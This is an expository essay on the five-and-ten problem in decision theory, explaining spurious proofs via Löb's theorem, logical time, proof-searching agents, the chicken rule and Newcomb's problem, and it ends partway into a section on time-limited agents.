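# An agent's ignorance of its own output: why a decision must come before self-knowledge in logical time

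## What it means for an agent not to know its own output yet

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual method is to work out what would follow from each action and take the one with the best expected result. This method runs into a difficulty when the agent is a computer program that can read its own source code. If the program is deterministic, meaning it has no random element, its code already settles which action it will return for any given input. A program that reasons well enough can work out what that action is. If it then considers what would follow from a different action, it is considering something it knows to be impossible. Under several ordinary ways of reasoning, it can reach absurd conclusions about the alternatives, and it may take the worse action because of them.

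Much of the work on this difficulty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California whose researchers wanted a precise account of good decisions for AI systems that reason about themselves. One diagnosis, the ignorance claim, is that an agent must evaluate its actions while its own output, the action its program returns, is still an open question for it. Because the code fixed the output from the start, "still open" must refer to the order in which the agent's reasoning runs, not to anything undecided in the world.

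### The other bill

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate the difficulty. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. The agent is a program A(), which returns 5 or 10. The universe is a program U(), which returns 10 if A() returns 10 and 5 if A() returns 5. The number U() returns is the amount of money the agent gets. Each program has access to the other's code.

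An outside observer can see that 10 is better by imagining different agents plugged into U() and comparing the results. This treats the universe as a function that takes the agent as an input. The agent is already part of the universe, so it has no such input to vary, and its own action is one more fact about the world it is reasoning about.

Suppose the code of A() makes it return 10. Then "A() = 5" is false in the same way as "7 is even", and no change of circumstance could have made it true. But to compare the two bills, the agent needs a sentence like "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", and the antecedent of that sentence is false. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raise the same puzzle in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for any deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so what are the actions it "could have taken"?

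What such a sentence is worth depends on how one reads "if". The standard reading in formal logic is the material conditional, on which "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in all other cases; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls it "logic's first surprise". For an agent that returns 10, all of the following are therefore true:

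- If A() = 5, then U() = 5.
- If A() = 5, then U() = 0.
- If A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000.

W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950 that if we read "if" as the material conditional, every statement about what would have happened comes out true, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes as obviously inadequate. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes the conditional's supposed faults to misapplication and misreading, which seems a fair description of the agent's trouble. The material conditional works well in mathematical proofs, so a program that proves theorems about code will use it. The program errs when it treats such a theorem as a forecast of what an action would bring about.

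A true but silly conditional does no harm unless the agent proves it, because the agent acts only on what it has proved. From the code of U(), the agent can prove "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" without knowing what A() returns. Suppose it also proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 0". U() cannot return both 5 and 0, so the two theorems together imply that A() does not return 5. In this problem, then, an agent that proves a wrong consequence of an action can easily prove that it does not take that action. As long as the agent's theorems rule out neither action, whatever it has proved about the money from either bill is correct, which is probably the best initial reason to take the ignorance claim seriously.

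Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to the material conditional, mostly based on possible worlds. C. I. Lewis required the material conditional to hold in every possible world, and Robert Stalnaker later proposed looking at a selected world in which the antecedent is true. Neither helps much here, because a given program returns the same output on a given input in every possible world. If the antecedent says that the program returns something else, Lewis's conditional is again true for every consequence, and Stalnaker's has no ordinary world to select. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent needs "counterlogicals", statements about what would follow from a logical impossibility, and most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover them.

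Conditional probability gives the agent no answer about a bill it is certain not to take, whereas the material conditional gives it every answer. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not take the $5, both numbers are 0 for that action, and 0/0 is undefined. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had seen the general point by 1931. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's entry, he describes two people who argue about "if p, then q?" while both are in doubt about p, and who each add p hypothetically to what they know. For someone certain that p is false, Ramsey wrote, the question "ceases to mean anything" except as one about what follows from laws or hypotheses. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, which is called off if the card turns out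 to be a heart. In the same way, if an agent is certain to take the $10, any bet on what will happen if it takes the $5 is called off.

An agent's ignorance of its own output is especially hard to model if the agent is a standard Bayesian reasoner, which holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own source code, it knows its action from the beginning, so there is no earlier stage at which it could have evaluated its options.

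### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Real reasoners are not omniscient and have to find things out by proof. Researchers usually study them using Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. PA proves facts about numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and also facts about programs, because numbers can encode a program and every step of its run. If a program halts and returns 10, PA proves that it does, if only by a proof that goes through every step of the run.

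Numbers can encode proofs too, so "P is provable in PA" can be written as the arithmetic statement that some number encodes a correct proof of P. PA can therefore prove statements about its own theorems. For example, it proves both that 2 + 2 = 4 and that "2 + 2 = 4" is provable. But provability is not the same as truth. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and showed that if PA is consistent, it does not prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

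In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite construction, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, three years later, was the general result that now carries Löb's name:

If PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P.

PA itself proves a version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "P is provable in PA". A simple example is Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. PA therefore proves that if the sentence is provable, then it holds, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence.

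The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses that PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only in the trivial case where it already proves P. This is surprising because everyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts the statement for every P. The discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates the limit with "2 + 2 = 5" as P. Since P is false, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to the material conditional "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove even that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable.

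MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by Patrick LaVictoire, gives his view that Löb's theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent choosing between two bills can face this self-reference. If P is a sentence about what the agent does, and the agent acts on finding a proof of P, then its acting may be what makes P true. "If P is provable, then P" can therefore hold by the agent's own design, which makes spurious proofs possible. A spurious proof validly shows that an action has some consequence, but the result is true only because the agent does not take the action.

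### Before and after, without a clock

The truths of arithmetic do not become true one after another, so it is not obvious what it means to evaluate actions "before" a fact about a program's output. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, calls this order "logical time". It is an informal ordering of logical facts by how they depend on each other, or by the order in which a reasoner works them out. For example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the continuation, loses in a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game is never played on a board, but the actual game depends on what happened in it and is therefore later in logical time.

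Logical order can conflict with chronological order. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver who is very good at reading faces will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver expects to be paid on reaching town. In a comment on Demski's post, dranorter observes that the hitchhiker should want to show that they have already settled whether to pay, although the payment itself is hours away. During the ride, the hitchhiker could reconsider and reach a logically later point at which they no longer intend to pay.

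Demski suggests a toy model in which a theorem prover produces every theorem in some order, such as shortest proofs first. A fact's position in logical time is the point at which the prover finds its proof. In this ordering, called derivation order, an agent's output is "not yet" known at a given stage if the prover has reached some theorems about the agent's situation but not the one that states the agent's output.

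An agent with limited resources may be able to prove what its output will be before it chooses. Suppose the agent checks every proof of up to a million symbols and then acts. A proof that records the agent's run step by step must include the entire search, so it is far longer than a million symbols and the agent cannot find it in time. But there may be a shorter proof that establishes the output without retracing the run, and Löb's theorem can provide such proofs. When one exists, the output still depends on the search, but the agent can find a theorem about the output partway through, and that theorem can determine how the search ends.

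Demski introduces logical time as an informal aid to intuition, asks readers not to take it too seriously, and declines to define it. A picture of logical time only shows which logical facts depend on which, and the notion "adds nothing, formally" to an account of that dependence. When another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, proposed "functional" as a better adjective than "logical", Demski preferred to keep in view the paradox that logical truth is timeless but any logical system has to reach its proofs in some order. That order isn't unique, because proof length depends on the axioms. A predictor that reasons with a stronger logic may have a short proof of something that the agent needs a long proof to establish.

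The advice to "decide early in logical time" is therefore of limited use. Until someone specifies an order, or says which facts depend on which, it mostly restates the claim that an agent does not yet know its own output.

### What an agent sees and what it controls

Garrabrant's *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You* (2018), which Demski credits with an earlier mention of logical time, pictures this dependence more explicitly. It treats the world as a network of nodes, one of which is the reasoner, with arrows running from each node to those it influences. If a path of arrows leads from a fact to the reasoner, the fact is in the reasoner's past, and the reasoner observes it. If a path leads from the reasoner to the fact, the fact is in the reasoner's future, and the reasoner controls it. Everything else is "space-like separated", a term from relativity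 theory for events too far apart to affect each other.

Past and future are again logical here. If a coin landed last week but affected neither the reasoner's observations nor the algorithm it is running, the coin's result is not in the reasoner's past. One could work out how the coin landed before or after working out what the reasoner does, and neither result would change the other. When a reasoner observes only part of something, Garrabrant would like to split it and put just the observed part in the past, but admits that this may not always be possible. In the five-and-ten problem, the code of U() is upstream of the agent's deliberation, while the agent's output and the money are downstream.

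Garrabrant then says that a reasoner knows its past but not its future or anything space-like separated from it, and adds in parentheses that talk of "knowing" things one controls may be a type error. This is a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, which philosophers would call a category mistake. The idea is that knowing means fitting a belief to an independent fact, whereas when one controls something, one makes the fact fit the belief.

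The usual case for Bayesian probability is roughly that anyone who departs from it could have predicted better in every possible world. This assumes that the facts do not depend on what the reasoner believes about them. Garrabrant's counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." A reasoner that gives it 0.3 makes it true and should have gone higher, while one that gives it 0.7 makes it false and should have gone lower. No probability fits the truth value that results from assigning it. Other beliefs have the opposite problem, because more than one expectation would turn out to be correct. One commenter's example is "I will go to the beach this evening." Someone who reliably does what they expect to do will be right whether they expect to go or not, so they cannot choose between the two expectations on evidence alone.

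The sharpest objection in the comments is that all this misunderstands probability theory. "None of the theorems from which it derived even refer to time", the commenter writes, referring mainly to Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability as the unique extension of ordinary propositional logic to uncertain statements. The commenter adds that detectives and historians use probabilities about the past every day, and that if a coin is tossed and covered in front of someone, the toss is in their past but they don't know how it landed. Another commenter has a good reply to these examples: Garrabrant defines "past" as what has reached the reasoner, so the covered face is not yet in the past.

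The objector is right that the theorems do not mention time, and adds that one can handle beliefs that affect the facts by putting the agent into the model. But if the model contains the agent's code, a reasoner that gives probability 1 to every logical truth is already certain of the agent's action, which is the situation that produced 0/0. Cox's theorem constrains how beliefs fit together, so it cannot help an agent choose between two sets of beliefs that fit together equally well and would each prove true if adopted. Garrabrant seems to have identified a real gap in the usual justifications. The post leaves open whether the right response is to stop assigning probabilities to one's own actions.

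### Four strengths of the ignorance claim

"The agent must not know its output yet" can mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in what they demand.

In the weakest sense, an agent does not know its own output yet if it has found no proof of that output by the time it evaluates its actions. Whether this condition holds depends on the order in which the agent derives statements. It can hold because the agent stopped searching early, and it can stop holding if the agent gets more time.

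A more demanding version requires that the theory the agent reasons with contain no proof, of any length, of what the agent will output. An ordinary program that halts cannot meet this condition if it reasons in PA, because PA can always prove what the program returns by tracing its steps. The condition makes sense for idealised agents whose choice is not an ordinary computation, such as one that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence.

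The third version, *no certainty*, replaces proof with probability and requires the agent to give each available action a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This avoids dividing by zero when computing probabilities conditional on an action. A logically omniscient reasoner is certain of every theorem, so if it meets this condition, its output cannot be provable. A limited reasoner might assign an action 0.9 because it hasn't yet found the proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe a way to enforce the condition, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This is a form of exploration, which means occasionally taking each action regardless of its estimated value. Soares and Fallenstein regard induced uncertainty as a partial and unsatisfactory remedy, because a conditional probability can be well defined and still poorly predict what the action would cause.

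Garrabrant's doubt about knowing what one controls suggests the most radical version, in which the agent assigns no probability at all to its own action. The formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the action, so this agent has to predict consequences some other way, for instance from a direct account of how outcomes depend on actions.

Some of these imply others, but they can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. If no proof exists, the agent has not found one, and an agent that assigns no probability to its action is not certain of it. But an agent with no proof of its output may still assign it probability 1 because it has always acted that way before.

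Different cases test different versions of this ignorance. Programs that search for proofs about their own payoffs show what happens when an agent finds a proof of its output too soon, and programs that deliberately act against any such proof show what an agent gains if none exists. The no-certainty version is the relevant one for logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical sentences and improve them as they compute. Asking a person to bet on their own choice tests whether a deliberator can have a probability for it at all. An agent that has no proof of its output and still chooses badly would show that the mildest kind of ignorance is not sufficient for choosing well, though it could still be necessary.

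## The agent that takes five dollars because it proved it would

An agent can reason its way to taking the $5 by ordinary supposition alone. In LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, the agent supposes that it takes the $5. Because it knows that it maximises money, it infers that the $5 must be more money than the $10, and concludes that it should take the $5.

The argument's conclusion is obviously wrong. An agent maximises money only if its choices come from comparing the amounts, but this agent uses "I maximise money" as a premise before it has compared them. Its reasoning therefore recommends whichever action it supposes first. If it had started by supposing that it takes the $10, the same reasoning would have recommended the $10.

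### An agent that cannot foresee its choice

Programs that search for proofs can make a version of this mistake, although one of the earliest, which Vladimir Slepnev described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), does not. This program, agent(), is part of another program, world(), and can read the code of both. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search ends, it returns the a paired with the largest u it has found.

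A commenter asked why the agent doesn't just run the world with each possible output plugged in and pick the best result. That would work for the two bills, but the agent is allowed to reason about its own code because the world might contain a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same output as agent(). A proof search can discover this connection and count both effects of the choice, whereas plugging in numbers only where agent() visibly appears would miss the second program's effect.

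Slepnev's agent is hard to mislead about the action it rejects. Suppose its theory proves that taking the $10 pays nothing. The theory also proves, from the code of the world, that taking the $10 pays $10. Taking the $10 therefore implies a contradiction, which implies everything, including a payoff of a million dollars. If the length limit allows a few more steps, the agent finds that theorem too. It chooses the action with the largest payoff it has found, so it takes the $10. But then "taking the $10 pays nothing" is false, and a sound theory, one that proves only truths, cannot have proved it.

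The same argument resolves what the wiki entry calls the "heavy ghost problem". In this problem, an agent reasons that it will never take the $5, because $10 is more. "I take the $5" is therefore false and implies any payoff, so taking the $5 appears to pay the most and the agent takes it. An agent with a sound theory cannot complete this reasoning about itself, because taking the $5 would make its own theorem false. LessWrong's *5 and 10* used to call the heavy ghost "a problem in" certain decision theories, but the current text has "raises a difficulty with", which seems more accurate.

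The error can occur when one program evaluates another. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that looks for proofs of the best outcome first. Suppose it looks for the best action available to a program that always returns "Low". PA proves that the program never returns "Med", and hence that if the program returns "Med", the best outcome follows. If the procedure considers "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med", even though "High" actually leads to the best outcome.

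Slepnev's agent also has trouble working out its own choice before it finishes searching. To prove that it will take the $10, it would have to prove that the rest of its search won't turn up a theorem assigning a higher payoff to the $5. An inconsistent theory would contain such a theorem, so the agent would have to assume that its own proof checker is consistent, which commenters on the post regarded as not allowed. The agent therefore stays ignorant of its output, though nobody designed it to.

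One of the comments contains an early statement of the ignorance claim, that "the decision itself should remain unknown" while the agent looks for what its decision influences. The commenter doesn't think this quite amounts to self-handicapping, because the decision depends on what the agent finds. The commenter also warns that an agent able to figure out its decision can, by default, come up with spurious arguments for any decision.

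### A proof that makes itself true

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012, posting as cousin_it) then built an agent that is misled by one. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's approach in which an agent asks what follows if its own algorithm behaves in a certain way. The example separates the agent, which obeys any valid proof about what is best, from the program that finds the proofs. Action 1 is taking the $5, and anything else counts as taking the $10.

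- The world, U(), returns 5 if A(Q()) = 1 and returns 10 otherwise.
- The agent, A(P), receives a proof P and checks it. Suppose P validly proves, for some action a and payoff u, that U() = u if A(Q()) = a, and that U() ≤ u if A(Q()) ≠ a. Then A returns a. If P proves nothing of the kind, A handles the problem by its own means.
- The proof finder, Q(), goes through all possible proofs until it reaches a proof of one particular sentence, X, and returns that proof.

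The sentence X is: "If A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() ≤ 5."

Slepnev first tried giving A a fixed proof P about A(P). That cannot work, because P would have to contain a statement that itself contains the whole of P. Q avoids this problem because it is a short program that generates the proof, so X can refer to the program instead of the proof. X and Q can refer to each other through quining, a standard programming technique that lets a program include a description of its own code.

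The argument that A takes the $5 then runs as follows.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q tries every proof in turn, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks the proof. It is valid, and it has the required form with a = 1 and u = 5, so A returns 1.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes "if A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5" true. "If A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() ≤ 5" is true as well, because its antecedent is false. So X is true.
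4. This reasoning only traces what certain programs do when they run, and the theory can carry it out for itself. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves X.
6. So Q really does find a proof of X, A really does return 1, and the agent gets $5 when it could have had $10.

The theory never proves anything false. From the code of U, it also proves "if A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() = 10", which seems to contradict the claim in X that U() would be at most 5. But the two theorems conflict only if A(Q()) ≠ 1, so together they prove that A(Q()) = 1, which is true. One commenter concluded that the proof system must be unsound, then withdrew the objection on noticing that A can make the claim in X true just by returning 1, whatever U would otherwise have paid.

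As that last deduction shows, X doesn't state that A returns 1, but this follows easily from X and the code of U. So when A evaluates the two bills, it already has something very close to a proof of its own choice, and the proof is valid only because A is going to act on it. The agent's output is settled too early in the derivation order.

Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev's agents build on, blamed two features of the set-up. Q rejects natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one, which Nesov compared to motivated scepticism, and A acts on whatever Q returns. Because A acts this way, there is guaranteed to be a proof for Q to find, even though such a selective search might be expected to run forever. Slepnev concludes that it isn't enough for a proof finder to return only valid proofs, because valid proofs can make an agent like this choose any action.

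### When the agent does its own searching

Q is a contrived program, but an agent isn't necessarily safe even if it does the searching itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an unsafe agent that spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. The programmer would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the $10 by default.

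If the agent finds a proof of the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, it returns 5, which makes the sentence true. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5. No other sentence with x greater than y can be made true this way, because the others all imply that the $5 bill pays 10, and the agent would refute them by taking it.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* reasonably objects that the argument conflates "the theory proves P" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". Löb's theorem only guarantees that a proof exists, and a search with a time limit might stop before finding it. This is a gap in the usual argument, but Andrew Critch's bounded form of the theorem, restated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), covers such searches. Let φ[k] be a sentence that mentions a length limit k.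 Suppose the theory proves, for every k above some threshold, that if φ[k] has a proof of length at most k, then φ[k] is true. Then the theory proves φ[k] for every sufficiently large k. A single general proof covers all these limits, and applying it to a given k adds little more than the symbols needed to write k down, so a search with a generous limit will find the proof and the agent will still take the five dollars.

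Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't, and this asymmetry lets the argument favour the $5. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers an agent with no such default. For each action, the agent asks an oracle about the possible payoffs in a fixed order until it finds one that PA can prove. It then takes the action with the highest of these payoffs. Because the agent uses an oracle, the length of proofs doesn't matter.

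Keeping the first provable payoff removes the protection that Slepnev's agent of 2010 enjoyed. That agent searched to the end and went by the largest payoff, so any absurdly low value for an action would have brought an absurdly high one with it. Benson-Tilsen's agent may stop at the low one. Its reasoning can then go like this, where the asterisks mark two steps that need special justification:

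1. PA proves "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", from the code of the universe.
2. (*) PA proves that the agent finds that proof.
3. PA proves that if "A() = 5" is provable, then "A() ≠ 10" is provable, since the agent returns only one action.
4. So PA proves that if "A() = 5" is provable, then "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is provable too, as a conditional with a false antecedent.
5. (*) PA proves that if "A() = 5" is provable, the agent finds the proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 0".
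6. In that case the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So PA proves "if 'A() = 5' is provable, then A() = 5".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5, and since PA is sound, the agent takes the $5.

Both marked steps assume that the agent will find a proof because one exists, which doesn't follow. If "A() = 5" is provable, then PA proves that the $10 bill pays 0, but also that it pays 10, or 3, or a million. The agent will record 0 only if it checks 0 before the other values. For the argument to run inside PA, PA must also be able to prove that the agent checks 0 first, so the agent needs to know the order of its own search.

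In any particular agent, the marked steps must fail for at least one of the bills. Otherwise the argument would also work with the two bills swapped. If "A() = 10" is provable, then so are "A() ≠ 5" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 0". If the agent finds a proof of the latter, it compares 10 with 0 and takes the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove A() = 10 as well as A() = 5, which is a contradiction.

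The order of the questions determines which bill the agent takes. If its first question about the $5 bill is whether it pays 5, and its first question about the $10 bill is whether it pays 0, the original argument succeeds and the agent takes the $5. If it first asks whether the $5 bill pays 0 and whether the $10 bill pays 10, the swapped argument succeeds and it takes the $10. The universe and the rule for comparing payoffs are the same in both cases. Benson-Tilsen also proves exactly how the search order determines the action, and examines the chicken rule, a clause that makes an agent take an action if it proves that it won't.

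### A race between two proofs

Most agents would not ask about payoffs in a fixed order. A more obvious design tries short proofs before long ones and acts on the first that shows one action to be better. In the plain five-and-ten problem, this agent takes the $10, as Demski and Garrabrant note, because what each bill pays is very easy to prove from the code of U() and the agent finds that proof first.

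Slepnev worried that this depends on the world being simple. Suppose U performs a long computation before it returns 10. A natural proof that the $10 is better has to establish the result of that computation, so a longer computation means a longer proof. The spurious proof in favour of the $5 stays about the same length because it never examines that branch of the code. It shows that A returns 1, and then any statement about what U would have done otherwise follows trivially. A designer who has the agent look first at actions that probably have short proofs could therefore get a spurious proof by accident, even without a malicious Q. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* concludes that the more complicated the universe is, the more likely it is that a spurious proof comes first.

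Slepnev's point about length looks right wherever the spurious proof exists, but it's less clear that one exists for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds. In the comments on Slepnev's post, orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which such an agent is certain to find a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. gRR tried several constructions, one of which ran into the gap that Benson-Tilsen later marked with asterisks. Applying Löb's theorem to a sentence S requires "if S is provable, then S", but A might find another proof earlier and act on that.

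In a later attempt, gRR had the world search for a proof of S and, on finding one, pay 5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else. This made S provable for every agent. But as gRR recognised, the construction no longer showed an agent making a mistake, because action 1 is the best choice in that world. Demski and Garrabrant say that in a sufficiently opaque universe the shortest proof will be spurious, which is a stronger claim than this exchange supports. There is still a problem, though, because the agent has no reason to expect to find the natural proof first.

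Slepnev ends with a variant in which the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, so the $5 is now the better choice. The spurious argument for X still works, and the agent takes the $5, which is now correct. But it would also have taken the $5 if the other branch had paid 10 or a million, because the proof doesn't depend on what that branch returns. The agent's winnings in this one world therefore don't reveal the flaw in its reasoning.

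### What the proof has to do with the choice

Agents that never compare their actions avoid the problem. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein contrasts maximisers with satisficers, which take an action once they have proved that it achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. A satisficer needs only a true conditional about the action it takes. Since it does take that action, the conditional cannot be true merely because its antecedent is false. A maximiser also needs a value for each action it doesn't take, and spurious proofs concern exactly those actions.

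The problem also affects agents that cannot prove which action is best, as realistic agents seldom can. Fallenstein shows this with the "meliorizer", an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action does better. If the fallback is the $10 and the agent proves that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 1, it takes the $5, which makes its statement about the $10 vacuously true. Slepnev's construction produces such a proof with little change. Many practical systems look for improvements on a default, so this extension matters more than the original case.

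A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the trouble to using the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if", rather than to timing, and says we shouldn't be surprised that this substitute has limits. The commenter considers the bug "really quite specific" and doesn't expect it to be hard to design formalisms without it. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees. He says an agent could ask what the universe pays to other programs that take each action, and that in his setting it would get the right values. He keeps the logical "if" because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and such an agent has to reason about its own output.

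The two diagnoses are closely related, because the logical "if" gives a bill the wrong value only when the theory can also prove that the agent doesn't take it. An agent therefore has to finish comparing the bills before it knows its output, unless it has a better "if" than the logical one.

A proof about an agent's output does harm when the agent uses it to produce that output. The output of Slepnev's 2010 agent, which takes the $10, has a proof in PA, but this does no damage because the agent never encounters the proof. In the 2012 example, A computes its action from the proof. To avoid the harm, an agent needs only the mildest form of ignorance, which is not having found such a proof by the time it compares the bills.

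This kind of circularity is not always bad. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* applies the bounded form of Löb's theorem to DupocBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. DupocBot defects unless it can prove, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When it faces a copy of itself and the limit is large enough, each program finds the proof and therefore cooperates. That proof is as self-fulfilling as the proof of X, but DupocBot doesn't use it to work out the payoff of defecting. The agent with the two bills uses its proof to judge what taking the $10 would be worth, which a proof that it takes the $5 cannot establish.

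## The agent that acts against any proof about its own action

A spurious proof can mislead an agent only if the agent finds the proof before it finishes comparing its actions. Slepnev's 2010 agent was safe because it happened to be bad at predicting its own choice. A designer can build in this ignorance deliberately by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that follows this rule, which Vladimir Nesov had worked out some months earlier. The agent A() is part of the universe U() and can read the code of both. It reasons in a theory S, such as PA, and can consult an oracle about what S proves. It then runs through three steps:

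1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest number found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov recalls in a comment on the post that his original wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

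If S proves only truths, the agent never has to act on this perverse-looking rule. A proof in S that the agent will not burn its money would make the agent burn it, and the theorem would be false. S therefore contains no such proof, and the rule affects only what S can prove.

### One box or two

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent then takes either the second box or both. In Slepnev's version the predictor runs the agent's code, so U() calls A() once to fill the boxes and once to see which boxes the agent takes. U() returns 1,000,000 if A() = 1 (taking only the second box) and 1,000 if A() = 2 (taking both).

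Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both follow from substituting 1 or 2 for each call to A() in the code of U(). The proofs do not depend on how A() works.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other number for either action. Suppose it also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return an action that S had proved it does not return, which contradicts the assumption that S is sound. The same argument works for A() = 2.

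So step 2 finds the right number for each action and no others, step 3 compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and the agent takes one box. The proof carries over to the five-and-ten problem and to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent. Slepnev had no good solution for players with different programs.

A reader asked why anyone needs this agent when a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev answered that the same agent works in many different universes. Like the 2010 agent, it finds its own copies, even if someone scrambles the code of U(), as long as S can prove the new program equivalent.

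The 2010 agent needed a limit on the length of proofs, which Slepnev came to regard as "a magic constant" with no basis in the universe's code. Without a limit, an agent that stops at the first payoff it proves might stop at a silly one. Nobody had a precise way to tell silly conditionals from serious ones. One commenter proposed that a conditional is silly if its shortest proof begins by disproving its antecedent. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by tweaking the theory to make some proofs longer than others. The chicken rule makes the distinction unnecessary, because S proves exactly one payoff for each action.

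### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make S inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference matters because a theory can be consistent and still prove falsehoods.

For the action that step 1 checks first, the consistency of S is enough to rule out a proof of A() ≠ a. If S had such a proof, S could also prove that the proof exists and therefore that step 1 returns a. S would then prove A() = a, a contradiction. For an action checked later, S would first have to prove that it contains no proof against any earlier action. Because an inconsistent theory proves everything, this would amount to S proving its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

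A consistent but unsound theory can therefore trigger the rule. Let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent"; S is consistent if PA is. Suppose the agent checks one-boxing first.

- S proves that PA proves everything, so S also proves that S itself proves everything, including A() ≠ 1.
- S therefore proves that step 1 returns 1, and hence that A() ≠ 2.
- S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A() ≠ 1, and the agent moves on to the other action.
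- The oracle reports that S proves A() ≠ 2, and the agent returns 2.

The agent takes both boxes, as it would have whatever they contained, and gets $1,000. The general form of this argument came out of the discussion under Slepnev's post. An agent that plays chicken relies on its theory being right about more than payoffs.

S cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma implies that S is consistent. A stronger theory can prove it, such as the standard axioms of set theory if S is PA. An outside observer can therefore prove that the agent takes one box. The agent's own theory contains no proof of this, however long, which is the demanding form of ignorance about its output. The agent is still a deterministic program, but in Slepnev's words "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach".

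### Ignorance with a time limit

Real programs have no oracle. Any program that halts without one has a provable output, so its designer can only delay the agent's discovery of the proof. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, shows how long the delay must be.

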